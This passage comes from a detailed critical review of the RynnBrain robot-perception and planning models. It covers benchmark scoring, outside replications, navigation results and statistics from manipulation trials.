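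GPT-5.2's results fit this explanation. It scored 70.5 on RynnBrain-Trajectory, ahead of every RynnBrain base model, but 11.2 on grounding. The trajectory score suggests that it can choose a frame and give coordinates in it when it knows the scale. Stricter scoring of boxes may account for some of the difference, since a trajectory earns partial credit for being close.

Some low scores have causes other than the format. The two grasp tests use the same instruction, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.0 on one but 4.8 on the other, so the software could read at least some of the model's answers. The model's score of 15.1 on RefSpatial-Bench also suggests that it was weak at giving coordinates in general.

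Unfamiliar formats can lower RynnBrain's scores too. *ACE-Brain-0.5* includes results for ScanRefer, in which a model must pick out a described object in a 3D scan of a room. RynnBrain-8B scored 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.5. Three other robot models also scored exactly 5.4, which suggests that 5.4 is the floor for models whose answers are unusable.

The instructions could also explain RynnBrain's drop on the text-reading test EgoTextVQA. Dang and colleagues told the models to answer in as much detail as possible. In the report's examples of reading text, the answers are a brand name and "on the sink". A model trained on many answers this short may give too little detail for the test.

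The zeros are weak evidence of which model sees better. In DAMO's defence, a robot's software does need answers it can read, but a developer who chose RoboBrain would write software for its format. The zeros matter less for RynnBrain's main comparisons, since Qwen3-VL, Cosmos-Reason2 and Gemini 3 Pro all scored around 60 or higher on grounding.

### Settings and judges

Dang and colleagues normally had the models choose the most probable token at every step. On ERQA, RoboSpatial and ShareRobot, they used random sampling instead because they found it could improve the results. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, to 0.2. This raises each probability to the fifth power before rescaling, so two tokens with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent end up at 88 and 12 per cent, and the answers change only occasionally.

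The larger concern is that DAMO chose the setting after seeing that it raised scores on the tests themselves, so some of the improvement may be luck. On ERQA's 400 questions, the standard error for a model that gets about 47 per cent right is 2.5 points. RynnBrain-8B's 2-point gain over Qwen3-VL-8B on that test is therefore weak evidence of improvement, regardless of how the setting was chosen.

DAMO also enlarged small pictures for RefSpatial-Bench and ShareRobot so that each produced at least 1,024 visual tokens. A 640 by 480 photograph would normally produce 300. More tokens for the same scene should help a model place a point accurately. Dang and colleagues don't say whether they tested rival models with enlarged pictures or with sampling.

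This affects even the comparison with RynnBrain's starting model. Eleven of Qwen3-VL-8B's 14 outside scores have no asterisk, so DAMO apparently took them from elsewhere. If so, part of the difference between the two models' scores could come from how different teams ran the tests.

Turning on Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mode seems to have lowered its scores for areas and trajectories by about 11 points each. Dang and colleagues give it 61.5 and 72.0 in their main table, but 50.7 and 60.6 in a separate comparison of models that reason before answering.

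Scores for the same model also vary between laboratories. DAMO ran Xiaomi's MiMo-Embodied on ShareRobot trajectory and got an error of 0.41, one of the worst results in its table of small models. *ACE-Brain-0.5* reports an error of 0.15 for the same model, which would have been the best in DAMO's table. The laboratories may have calculated the error differently, in which case the two figures are not comparable.

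The reported scores may also contain copying errors. *RynnBrain 1.1* lists identical scores for the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Cosmos-Reason2 on four tests (60.0, 37.6, 83.9 and 64.0). Scores from two different models would very rarely match to a tenth of a point on all four.

Some tests use another model to mark answers. GPT-4o does this in RynnBrain-Bench, and QAEgo4D uses a model that gives marks from 0 to 5. These models may give higher marks to answers worded like the reference answer. On DAMO's own tests, RynnBrain's wording should be closer to the reference than a rival's, because its training data is similar to the tests. Having people mark a few hundred answers without knowing which model wrote them would show whether wording affects the marks, but the report includes no such check.

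DAMO published its instructions and most of its settings, and anyone can download the models. Outsiders can therefore repeat the tests, though few seem to have done so.

### Scores from outside DAMO

*ACE-Brain-0.5*, dated 7 July 2026, compares 11 robot models on 24 tests. Seven of the tests also appear in DAMO's February report, and RynnBrain-8B's scores on all seven are identical, including 71.0 on VSI-Bench and 0.35 on ShareRobot trajectory. New runs would almost certainly have differed by a tenth of a point on at least one test, so the ACE-Brain Team very likely copied DAMO's figures. Its navigation results for RynnBrain-Nav also match DAMO's, so neither set of numbers independently supports DAMO's results.

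The other 17 scores are new:

| Test | Subject | RynnBrain-8B | Best other robot model | RynnBrain's rank of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial | Relative positions | 80.0 | 82.9 | 2 |
| SPAR-Bench | Spatial relations and distances | 49.8 | 54.8 | 2 |
| SAT | Movement and viewpoint | 78.0 | 92.0 | 5 |
| MMSI-Video | Spatial reasoning over video | 27.5 | 31.3 | 7 (tied) |
| PointArena | Pointing at described things | 65.8 | 71.4 | 4 |
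| RoboAfford | Where to act on an object | 50.3 | 84.0 | 7 |
| ScanQA | Questions about 3D scans | 60.2 | 101.5 | 9 |
| SQA3D | Questions from a given position in a scan | 43.3 | 62.6 | 9 |
| Scan2Cap | Describing objects in a scan | 2.8 | 89.7 | 8 |
| ScanRefer | Finding one object in a scan | 5.4 | 70.2 | 5 (tied) |
| Multi3DRef | Finding several objects in a scan | 8.1 | 72.4 | 6 (tied) |
| MME-RealWorld | Driving scenes | 68.7 | 71.2 | 2 |
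| MAPLM | Maps and traffic | 68.2 | 77.8 | 4 |
| DriveAction | Driving decisions | 76.3 | 81.3 | 11 |
| NuScenesQA | Questions over six car cameras | 29.5 | 58.8 | 8 |
| NuPlanQA | Traffic and driving decisions | 81.8 | 91.7 | 8 |
| LingoQA | Questions about driving video | 57.8 | 71.4 | 6 |

(ScanQA's main score can exceed 100.)

RynnBrain-8B ranks first or ties for first on four of the seven tests with copied scores, but on none of these 17. Much of this difference comes from the choice of tests. DAMO did not design RynnBrain for driving, and the ACE-Brain Team trained its own model on 3D scenes. On the first six tests in the table, which are closest to RynnBrain's purpose, it ranks between second and seventh. These rankings make it one of several good models, without the wide leads it has in DAMO's tables.

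RynnBrain's most surprising result is its RoboAfford score of 50.3, far behind the leaders, even though DAMO's training data includes a large amount of material from the RoboAfford project. Either training on that material did not help enough on the test, or the ACE-Brain Team ran RynnBrain in a way that did not suit it. The team, a competitor, was not always careful about RynnBrain. In one table it marks RynnBrain as unable to navigate, but in another it lists RynnBrain-Nav among the navigation models.

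EmbSpatial is the only test that allows a direct check of DAMO's score against another laboratory's. The ACE-Brain Team published 80.0 for RynnBrain-8B more than three weeks before DAMO reported 80.4 in *RynnBrain 1.1*. The February report did not include this test, so the team could not have copied the score from it. The close agreement is good evidence that DAMO's number is sound, but only for one test out of many.

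In another outside result from a competitor, RynnBrain lost to Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2 on Nvidia's own test. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026) also uses RynnBrain-8B as a baseline, but it does so for general abilities, alongside ordinary language models, so the comparison has little bearing on DAMO's claims about seeing and locating things.

The most careful outside comparison comes from DeepCybo, which makes a competing model also based on Qwen3-VL. According to the *PhysBrain 1.5* model card, DeepCybo ran all the comparison models itself on 28 tests, using a single scoring method for each test. It gave every model the same image resolution and number of video frames, and followed each model's recommended instructions and point format where possible. This addresses several of the problems in DAMO's comparison, although a competitor still chose the tests.

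DeepCybo also scores pointing differently. On ten tests it uses F1, which combines the share of the model's points that are correct (precision) with the share of the targets it found (recall). If a picture contains three mugs and a model correctly marks only one, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/3. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.5. The same answer would get full marks under a score that measures only precision, like the one DAMO uses for areas in RynnBrain-Bench. The ten tests include RefSpatial-Bench and RoboSpatial, so DeepCybo's scores on those two can't be compared directly with DAMO's.

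The accompanying technical report, *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026), lists an average score of 72.5 for the company's 8-billion-parameter model. The strongest open rival, Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0, averages 66.0, so if RynnBrain was among the open models tested, it averaged at most 66.0.

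## Controlled comparisons for reasoning and navigation

DeepCybo's ranking, like DAMO's, compares models that differ in size, training data and starting point, so it can't show which difference led to a higher score. A controlled comparison changes one part of the recipe and keeps the rest, so any sizeable change in the score should come from that part. *C²Nav* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, applies this distinction to its own results. It interprets matched comparisons directly but does not treat small differences between papers as statistically significant.

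DAMO ran several controlled comparisons for RynnBrain-Nav. For RynnBrain-CoP, readers have to assemble a rougher one from two tables.

### What chain-of-point reasoning adds

RynnBrain-CoP-8B, which writes out its reasoning with coordinates, started from RynnBrain-8B. Dang and colleagues compare it with other developers' models that reason before they answer, but not with RynnBrain-8B itself. However, their main table gives RynnBrain-8B's scores on what appear to be the same three parts of RynnBrain-Bench, since GPT-5.2 has identical scores in both places.

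| Model | Affordance | Area | Trajectory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-8B | 90.4 | 56.2 | 64.5 | 70.4 |
| RynnBrain-CoP-8B | 90.3 | 59.6 | 71.2 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, thinking enabled | 83.9 | 50.7 | 60.6 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, main table | 86.0 | 61.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.9 | 30.0 | 63.4 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 56.7 | 20.4 | 46.9 | 41.3 |

CoP gains 6.7 points on trajectories, 3.4 on areas and nothing on affordance points. Dang and colleagues write that it improves complex tasks such as trajectory prediction by about 7 per cent, which is close to the trajectory gain but twice the average gain. They also say that CoP is the only model in their comparison to score above 90 on affordance points, although the plain 8B had already done so.

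Even the trajectory gain may not come from the reasoning. CoP also had extra training on these three kinds of question, and its reinforcement learning rewarded trajectories using the same distance measure as the benchmark. A model trained on the same questions with the same rewards, but to answer directly, might have improved as much. Dang and colleagues do not report testing such a model.

CoP's lead over Gemini 3 Pro depends on which Gemini scores one uses. With thinking enabled, Gemini averages 8.6 points less than CoP. With the scores from the main table, CoP leads by only half a point on average, and Gemini is ahead on areas and trajectories. Dang and colleagues don't say what setting produced the higher scores. A developer choosing between the two models would presumably run Gemini in whichever mode works better, so the main table gives the fairer comparison.

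Qwen3-VL-8B's separate Thinking version does even worse, averaging 17 points less than the ordinary version that DAMO started from. This might support DAMO's argument that reasoning in text alone drifts away from the picture. But the Thinking version may also have failed more often to give its answer in DAMO's notation. Xiaomi's MiMo-Embodied, moreover, averaged about the same in both tables (65.0 and 65.8). These scores show at most that CoP can write out its reasoning without losing accuracy, which some other models could not do.

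By July, DAMO had reached similar scores without a separate CoP model. *RynnBrain 1.1* reports scores of 90.7, 59.6 and 70.0 for the new 9B base model. That model started from the newer Qwen3.5, and its general training data included some reasoning examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of CoP either.

### How the navigation tests keep score

DAMO tested RynnBrain-Nav in the Habitat simulator on R2R and RxR routes, in buildings that were not in the navigation training routes. *DeepInsight II* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,839 of these test routes for R2R and 3,669 for the English part of RxR. RxR is the harder test because, according to *Three-Step Nav* (2026), its directions and paths are longer and the robot is more likely to get stuck.

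The main measures are:

- **Success rate:** the share of routes on which the robot stops within 3 metres of the goal.
- **Oracle success rate:** the share on which it comes within 3 metres at any point, wherever it ends up. This is the success rate it would have if someone told it when to stop.
- **Navigation error:** the average distance that remains between the robot and the goal at the end.
- **Success weighted by path length (SPL):** a success rate that gives less credit for detours.

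The formula for SPL is:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ \ell_i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of routes, $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path and $p_i$ is the distance the robot travelled. If the shortest path is 8 metres and the robot stops at the goal after 10, the route contributes 0.8. If the robot takes the shortest path to the goal but stops 4 metres past it, the route contributes 0, though it still counts towards oracle success.

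RxR results also include nDTW, which measures how closely the robot's whole path follows the reference path. A robot that takes a shortcut can reach the goal and still get a lower nDTW score.

### RynnBrain-Nav's results

The table compares RynnBrain-Nav with three earlier models from Dang and colleagues' table. Like RynnBrain-Nav, StreamVLN uses a single ordinary camera. ETPNav and ScaleVLN (which shares its name with the route collection) also use panoramic views, depth measurements and a record of the robot's own movement.

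| Measure | RynnBrain-Nav-8B | StreamVLN | ETPNav | ScaleVLN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R success (%) | 58.6 | 56.9 | 57.0 | 55.0 |
| R2R oracle success (%) | 71.6 | 64.2 | 65.0 | – |
| R2R SPL | 49.6 | 51.9 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| R2R navigation error (m) | 4.92 | 4.98 | 4.71 | 4.80 |
| RxR success (%) | 56.1 | 52.9 | 54.7 | – |
| RxR SPL | 49.6 | 46.0 | 44.8 | – |
| RxR nDTW | 59.6 | 61.9 | 61.9 | – |
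| RxR navigation error (m) | 6.20 | 6.22 | 5.64 | – |

RynnBrain-Nav has the highest success rate on both tests, with less equipment than two of its rivals. But Dang and colleagues claim more than their table supports. They write that the model has the lowest navigation error on R2R, but ETPNav and ScaleVLN have lower errors. They also rank its SPL on R2R second, when it is third. For RxR, they again claim the lowest error and give it as 4.92 metres, which is the R2R figure. The table lists 6.20 metres for RxR, and ETPNav's error is lower. The claims about navigation error hold only among the models that use a single camera.

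RynnBrain-Nav's oracle success rate on R2R is 13 points higher than its success rate, the largest gap in Dang and colleagues' table. On about 240 routes, it came within 3 metres of the goal but ended up farther away. Dang and colleagues conclude that it generally navigates well but is imprecise about stopping.

That is probably part of the explanation. A route may need 45 commands, and only the last is "stop", so the training data contains few examples of it. Alibaba's Qwen team allowed for this imbalance in some of the training data for its own navigation model. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping every stop and turn in the point-to-point routes but only 45 per cent of the forward steps.

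Another part may come from wandering, since a robot that walks farther passes more places and is more likely to come near the goal by accident. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average path efficiency on successful routes. For R2R it is 85 per cent for RynnBrain-Nav and 91 per cent for StreamVLN, so RynnBrain-Nav takes longer detours. Its oracle success of 71.6 per cent therefore overstates how often it came near the goal by navigating correctly.

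The lead over StreamVLN on R2R is only 1.7 points, or about 31 routes, and could easily be luck. In *One Agent to Guide Them All* (2026), one navigation system's success rate varied by about 0.8 points either way over three runs. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) reports a spread of 1.4 points either way for a model on RxR. The 3.2-point lead on RxR is more convincing.

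The table also omits some stronger models. JanusVLN (2025, according to the reference list of *LiveVLN*, 2026) had a published success rate of 60.5 per cent on R2R, also with a single camera. NaVIDA, from January 2026, had 61.4 per cent. DAMO might have missed a paper published a few weeks before its own report, but JanusVLN was several months old. "State of the art" was therefore too strong a claim for RynnBrain-Nav on R2R.

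### A re-run under equal conditions

Li and colleagues, who work at the robotics division of the Chinese carmaker XPENG, ran the released versions of RynnBrain-Nav, JanusVLN and StreamVLN themselves. They gave all three the same routes, one camera and at most 500 steps per route. These are the R2R results:

| Model | Published success (%) | Success in the re-run (%) | Oracle success in the re-run (%) | SPL in the re-run |
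|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-Nav | 58.6 | 57.3 | 69.6 | 48.0 |
| JanusVLN | 60.5 | 57.3 | 62.9 | 53.0 |
| StreamVLN | 56.4 | 55.9 | 63.1 | 50.0 |

JanusVLN's published lead disappears, and before rounding, RynnBrain-Nav is ahead by 0.05 points, or one route out of 1,839. RynnBrain-Nav also has the least efficient paths of the three and by far the largest difference between oracle success and success (12.2 points), so its trouble with stopping was not specific to DAMO's own run. On RxR, RynnBrain-Nav's success rate, SPL and nDTW were all within 1.3 points of the published figures.

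This evidence is stronger than that behind most of RynnBrain's benchmark scores, because Li and colleagues ran the model instead of copying DAMO's numbers. It may not be fully independent, though, because the name Jiangpin Liu appears in both reports' author lists, and DAMO's report lists Liu as a contributor to the navigation work.

### Changing one part of the recipe

DAMO's most informative navigation test compared RynnBrain with plain Qwen3-VL as the base model. Dang and colleagues trained both at several sizes on the same navigation data, without the repeated DAgger rounds, and evaluated them on R2R. RynnBrain did better at every size. At 2B, it led by 7.2 points in success rate and 7.6 in SPL.

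A lead of 7.2 points is about 130 routes, more than ordinary variation between runs would explain. Both models had the same architecture and navigation training, so DAMO's earlier training on objects, places and first-person video evidently made the small model a better starting point. The test doesn't show which part of that earlier training helped. It might be the practice in locating things, or just the millions of extra samples, many filmed indoors.

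The mixture-of-experts model has 30 billion parameters but failed to beat the 8B models in the early stages of navigation training. Dang and colleagues suggest that this type of network may not suit navigation, or may need different training. But the result isn't very surprising, since only 3 billion of the model's parameters are active. Larger models also don't reliably score higher on R2R. In results collected by Hong, Cai and colleagues (2026) in *SimpleVLN*, the single-camera version of Qwen-RobotNav scored 66.9 per cent with 4 billion parameters and 65.7 per cent with 8 billion.

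DAgger, in which the model learns to correct its own mistakes, made a large difference:

| Stage of training | R2R success (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect routes only | 50.6 | – |
| After the first DAgger round | 56.4 | 5.8 |
| After the second | 58.5 | 2.1 |

The third round added very little, and the final published score is 58.6. Without DAgger, RynnBrain-Nav would have been well behind StreamVLN. Hong and colleagues found similar gains, 7.5 points on R2R and 8.1 on RxR, when they added DAgger data to the training of a plain 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. In both cases the model also got more training data, so some of the gain may come from the amount of data rather than the corrections.

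Hong and colleagues also tested RynnBrain-Nav's dialogue format, which keeps all earlier pictures and commands. Their alternative gives the model a fresh prompt for each decision, containing the directions, the current picture and up to eight earlier ones. With the same 4-billion-parameter model trained only on R2R routes, the success rate was 35.7 per cent with the dialogue format and 53.6 per cent with fresh prompts. Outputting several commands at a time instead of one separately accounted for 8 points.

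The 18-point difference probably overstates how weak dialogues are. The dialogue model in *StreamVLN* (2025), which keeps a sliding window of recent turns and compresses older pictures, scored far above 35.7 per cent. Still, choices about the prompt can evidently change the score by more than the 7.2 points from DAMO's pretraining. Nobody seems to have tried RynnBrain with Hong and colleagues' recipe, so it is unclear how much of its advantage over Qwen3-VL would remain.

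### Navigation models later in 2026

RynnBrain-Nav's scores did not stay competitive for long:

| Model | Month in 2026 | R2R success (%) | RxR success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-Nav-8B | February | 58.6 | 56.1 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B, one camera | June | 65.7 | 73.4 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B, panoramic cameras | June | 72.1 | 76.5 |
| SimpleVLN, from Qwen3-VL-8B | October | 74.4 | 76.4 |
| SimpleVLN, from Qwen3.5-9B | October | 76.7 | 80.1 |
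| PoseVLN | November | 64.6 | 62.0 |
| EmbodiedBrain, 100 routes per test | November | 81.0 | 81.0 |

Qwen-RobotNav comes from another part of Alibaba and builds on Qwen3-VL rather than RynnBrain. The Qwen team trained it on 15.6 million samples, mostly of movement, while DAMO used 750,000 navigation clips.

SimpleVLN is the closest comparison because one version has the same original starting point as RynnBrain-Nav-8B. Hong and colleagues trained that version without DAMO's embodied pretraining and reached 64.2 per cent success on R2R with imitation and DAgger alone. They then added reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the robot stopped within 3 metres of the goal and 0 otherwise, and success rose to 74.4 per cent. The difference between oracle success and success fell from 9.1 to 4.8 points, so the reward did help the model stop in the right place. The gain from reinforcement learning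 varies with the method. In *Revisiting Topological Graphs for Macro Action based Closed-loop Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it raised R2R success from 65.1 to 68.1 per cent.

*EmbodiedBrain* (2026) reports the highest scores, which came from a general-purpose vision-language model working with what the paper calls a 3D visual harness. The tests used samples of 100 routes, so the scores have a standard error of about 4 points. A sample can also be unusually hard or easy. OmniNav, a rival model, scored 67 per cent on the RxR sample, while Hong and colleagues' table gives it 73.6 per cent on the full test.

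Any of these scores may be somewhat inflated, because developers can test on the public validation routes as often as they like and keep whichever version of a model does best. *PoseVLN* (2026) reports that the official server for the R2R test with hidden answers closed in January 2026, and that the organisers now recommend using the public routes.

The simulated buildings are scans of real ones, mostly homes, with no moving people or doors. Dang and colleagues show two example runs of RynnBrain-Nav in real buildings. In one, the robot goes towards a black chair, turns left, passes a whiteboard and stops at a red fire hydrant. In the other, it leaves a room, passes a white desk and stops in front of some vending machines. They do not say how many attempts the robot made or how many failed. Hong and colleagues also show a four-legged robot following directions in real buildings, but do not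 give a success rate.

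## Trials with human hands and a robot arm

In February 2026, DAMO published demonstrations and two sets of counted trials for tasks in which a robot has to handle objects. A person handled the objects in one set, and a robot arm did in the other.

### What the demonstrations show

The best-known video shows a robot identifying pieces of fruit and putting them in a basket. PYMNTS's *Alibaba Debuts AI That Helps Robots Understand Their Surroundings* repeats CNBC's account, including the remark that such tasks look simple but involve complex AI. eWeek's *Alibaba Launches RynnBrain AI Model for Robots* describes the same scene. RynnBrain's base and planning models don't output motor commands, so a separate controller must have moved the robot.

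Dang and colleagues add several picture sequences in their report. These look alike at first glance, but what happens to the model's instructions differs:

| Demonstration | What the model does | Who or what moves the objects |
|---|---|---|
| Launch video | Identifies fruit that goes into a basket | A robot |
| Sequence based on AgiBot World | Plans one step from an existing recording | Nobody acts on the plan |
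| Two sequences of longer tasks | Plans step after step | A person holding a gripper |
| One sequence of a longer task | Plans step after step | RynnBrain-VLA, controlling an arm |

In the third row, the person's skill produces the careful grip on a pen or a fork, and RynnBrain selects only what to pick up and where to put it.

Dang and colleagues' project page has more videos under the heading "Real-Robot Demos". The accompanying text doesn't include the number of attempts, any failures or the playback speed, so a video of a finished task shows only that the system managed it at least once. Playback speed matters because robotics groups often speed up their videos, and a robot that takes ten minutes to clear a table is much less useful than one that takes two.

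### Resuming an interrupted task

According to 勃潺 and Zhang, DAMO said at the launch that RynnBrain lets a robot resume an interrupted task. But Dang and colleagues report no trial in which anyone interrupted a robot.

Such a trial would be easy to run with the existing tasks. Someone could stop the desk tidying after the first pen, have the robot set out some cups, and then send it back to the desk. Testers could then compare how much of the remaining work it completed with the results of uninterrupted runs. In a harder version, someone would move one of the pens while the robot was busy with the cups, so that its old pictures showed the pen in the wrong place.

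The closest evidence for the claim is that RynnBrain-Plan kept track of its earlier instructions within a single task in the planning trials below. This makes the claim plausible, since an interruption would add instructions about a second task to the same conversation. But the model would also have to work out which instructions belonged to which task, and DAMO's published planning prompt contains only one goal.

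### A person in place of the arm

In the planning trials, RynnBrain-Plan generated an instruction with coordinates from its view of the scene. A person carried it out with a Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a handheld gripper that other researchers designed for teaching robots without a robot present. The model then planned the next step. Dang and colleagues treat the person as a fully reliable controller, so any failure should come from the planner.

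They used four tasks at three levels of difficulty:

| Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting fruit | Put each type in its own row | Place the rows on either side of a mug | The same, but leave the fruit in a bowl alone |
| Tidying a desk | Thin pens in the holder, thick ones in the order red, black; no rubbish left | Adds a blue pen and used paper cups | Same wording as medium |
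| Setting out tableware | Share it among three people | The same, with cups on each person's right | Four people, with cups on the right |
| Clearing a table | Two forks, two pens, a plate and a pen holder | Adds a plate and two cups | Adds rubbish and a bin |

The report gives the same instruction for the medium and hard desk tasks. Dang and colleagues say the scenes also become more complex, so the hard desk may have had more on it. One of the two instructions may also be a copying error.

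DAMO had trained the planner on demonstrations of the first three tasks but not of clearing a table. DAMO ran each test five times and averaged the results. Trained annotators scored task progress, the percentage of sub-tasks completed by the end of the run. This measure, which DAMO took from an earlier robot system called Hi Robot, gives partial credit, unlike a success rate. A robot that sets three of four places correctly gets most of the points.

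The last two columns below are for versions that DAMO trained only on single exchanges, with no record of earlier steps:

| Task | Difficulty | Plan-8B | Plan-30B-A3B | 8B, single exchanges | 30B-A3B, single exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting fruit | Easy | 100 | 85 | 72 | 75 |
| | Medium | 100 | 91 | 20 | 30 |
| | Hard | 75 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Tidying a desk | Easy | 100 | 84 | 60 | 58 |
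| | Medium | 41 | 92 | 0 | 10 |
| | Hard | 55 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Tableware | Easy | 92 | 95 | 34 | 28 |
| | Medium | 61 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| | Hard | 78 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Clearing a table | Easy | 100 | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| | Medium | 71 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| | Hard | 30 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 75 | 84 | 23 | 25 |

These are good results for a few hundred demonstrations, at least on tasks like these. However, the trained tasks stay close to the training material. One training prompt in the report's appendix matches the medium desk instruction almost word for word, but without the paper cups.

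The 8B model beats the 30B on five of the 12 tests: all three levels of fruit sorting, the easy desk test and the hard tableware test. Across the three trained tasks, the 30B averages 80 and the 8B 78. Most of the 30B's overall lead comes from clearing a table, where it averages 97 and the 8B 67.

Most of the individual differences are too small to interpret. With five runs, one complete failure instead of a success lowers the average by 20 points, and Dang and colleagues do not publish how much the runs varied. Oddly, the model did better on the hard version than on the medium one in four of the eight comparisons.

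The hard table is an exception, since the difference between the models there is probably real. The 30B averaged 100, which means it completed every sub-task in all five runs, while the 8B's average of 30 means it can have done so at most once. Dang and colleagues describe this as an "emergent capacity" of the larger model to handle complex, unseen constraints, but one task is weak evidence for that claim.

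The table-clearing task also has more in common with the training demonstrations than Dang and colleagues' term for it, "out-of-distribution", suggests. The demonstrations included putting pens in a holder and removing rubbish at the desk, and handling cups in the tableware task, but not doing all of this in one go from an instruction as short as "bus the table". Recombining familiar steps is useful for a household robot, but the trials provide little evidence of how the model would handle a task such as folding laundry, which shares hardly any steps with the demonstrations.

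Using a person also hides some planning errors. If the model marks a point slightly beside a fork, a person who reads "fork" will pick it up anyway, while an arm might close its gripper on the tablecloth. Dang and colleagues do not say whether the operator had to follow the coordinates literally, or whether the annotators knew which model they were scoring. High task progress therefore shows that the model chose sensible steps in a sensible order, but not how precise its points were.

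### With and without the earlier steps

The versions trained on single exchanges scored zero on every hard task. They averaged 23 and 25 overall, about a third of the ordinary versions' scores, and model size made almost no difference. Dang and colleagues conclude that a planner needs the history of a task to keep track of it.

Lack of memory is a poor explanation for scores of exactly zero, although history very likely does matter, as in the earlier example of the key in the drawer. The first step of a task has no history, so a model without memory should usually complete it and make some progress before failing at a later step. The single-exchange models completed 90 and 95 per cent of the sub-tasks on the easy table, but none in any run with another plate and two cups on the table.

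Something else must have gone wrong in those runs. Dang and colleagues do not describe the failures, but the model may have repeated an unusable first instruction, or the annotators may have given no credit once the order broke down. They call the single-exchange models' success on easy tasks "prohibitively low", which fits the tableware results (34 and 28) but not the table clearing.

The two versions differ in training format and, it seems, in the information available during the trial, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. Deleting the earlier turns during trials of a model trained on full dialogues would separate the two. Dang and colleagues also don't say whether the single-exchange version was trained on the same demonstrations, cut into separate steps, or on a different set.

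### The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL

According to 勃潺, DAMO said at the launch that a few hundred training examples were enough for a RynnBrain-based planner to surpass Gemini 3 Pro. In the planning trials, which are the evidence for this claim, the 30B planner outperformed Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL 30B on every test except the medium tableware test.

The margins were large on some of the hard tasks. Dang and colleagues report that the 30B planner reached 75 on the hard desk task, while both rivals made almost no progress. On the hard table task, Gemini scored about 60, roughly twice RynnBrain-Plan-8B's 30, and Qwen3-VL stayed below 10. The launch claim holds for DAMO's larger planner, but the smaller one doesn't meet it on every task.

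RynnBrain-Plan learned each trained task from 100 demonstrations. Gemini and Qwen3-VL probably had no such training. Dang and colleagues don't mention any, and they label the rival models "Finetuned" in the arm trials but not in the planning trials.

It is also unclear whether the rival models had access to their own earlier instructions. If they did not, their near-zero scores on the hard desk task would be unsurprising, since RynnBrain's own single-exchange versions scored zero there too. Gemini's score of 60 on the hard table task suggests that it did have this history, because RynnBrain scored zero there without it, but Gemini may have been good enough to do the task without the history.

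For a developer who wants a planner for a known set of jobs, this result shows that a small open model trained on 300 demonstrations can beat a large general model that has none. It doesn't show that RynnBrain is a better starting point for such training than Qwen3-VL, the model it came from, because DAMO didn't train Qwen3-VL on the same 300 dialogues. DAMO did make this kind of comparison for navigation and the arm.

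### Thirty attempts with a robot arm

Dang and colleagues separately tested RynnBrain-VLA, the policy that turns an instruction into movement, in three scenes. Two scenes each had four objects of two kinds, with more of one kind than the other. The task was to pick up bread in one and a bowl in the other. The third scene had an even mix of six objects. Each model made ten attempts per scene, and the researchers randomly changed the arrangement and the target each time.

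They compared RynnBrain-VLA with two other policies. One started from Qwen3-VL and had the same design and training data. The other was π0.5, a ready-made vision-language-action model and the successor to π0, which they trained further and gave the same starting picture and instruction format. In this table, the published rates are converted to numbers of attempts:

| Result | RynnBrain-VLA | Qwen3-VL version | π0.5 |
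|---|---|---|---|
| Picked up the right object: bread (of 10) | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Bowl (of 10) | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Mixed scene (of 10) | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| **Picked up the right object, total (of 30)** | **23** | **18** | **14** |
| Touched the right object first (of 30) | 29 | 30 | 17 |
| Picked up any object (of 30) | 24 | 18 | 20 |

RynnBrain-VLA has the best total, but 30 attempts leave a lot of room for luck. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit a result reasonably well. By the Wilson method, which suits small samples, the intervals are:

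| Model | Observed success (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-VLA | 77 | 59 to 88 |
| Qwen3-VL version | 60 | 42 to 75 |
| π0.5 | 47 | 30 to 64 |

Overlapping intervals don't show whether two models differ, so a direct test of the difference is better. If RynnBrain-VLA and the Qwen3-VL version were equally good, a gap of five or more successes would occur about 27 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). A gap of nine or more, as between RynnBrain-VLA and π0.5, would occur about 3 per cent of the time if those two were equally good. RynnBrain-VLA's lead over π0.5 is therefore fairly convincing, but its lead over the Qwen3-VL version is only suggestive.

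If the true rates were 77 and 60 per cent, DAMO would have needed about 120 attempts per model for a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result. Giving every model the same arrangements would also have helped, because random ones may happen to be easier for one model than for another.

### Finding an object and holding it

The lower rows of the results table show that the two rival policies failed in different ways.

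The Qwen3-VL version went to the right object every time, but failed to pick it up in 12 of the 30 attempts. RynnBrain-VLA touched the right object first in 29 attempts and picked it up in 23 of them, or 79 per cent. π0.5 went to the right object first only 17 times. Assuming it never touched a wrong object and then corrected itself, it succeeded in 14 of those cases, or 82 per cent, about the same rate as RynnBrain-VLA.

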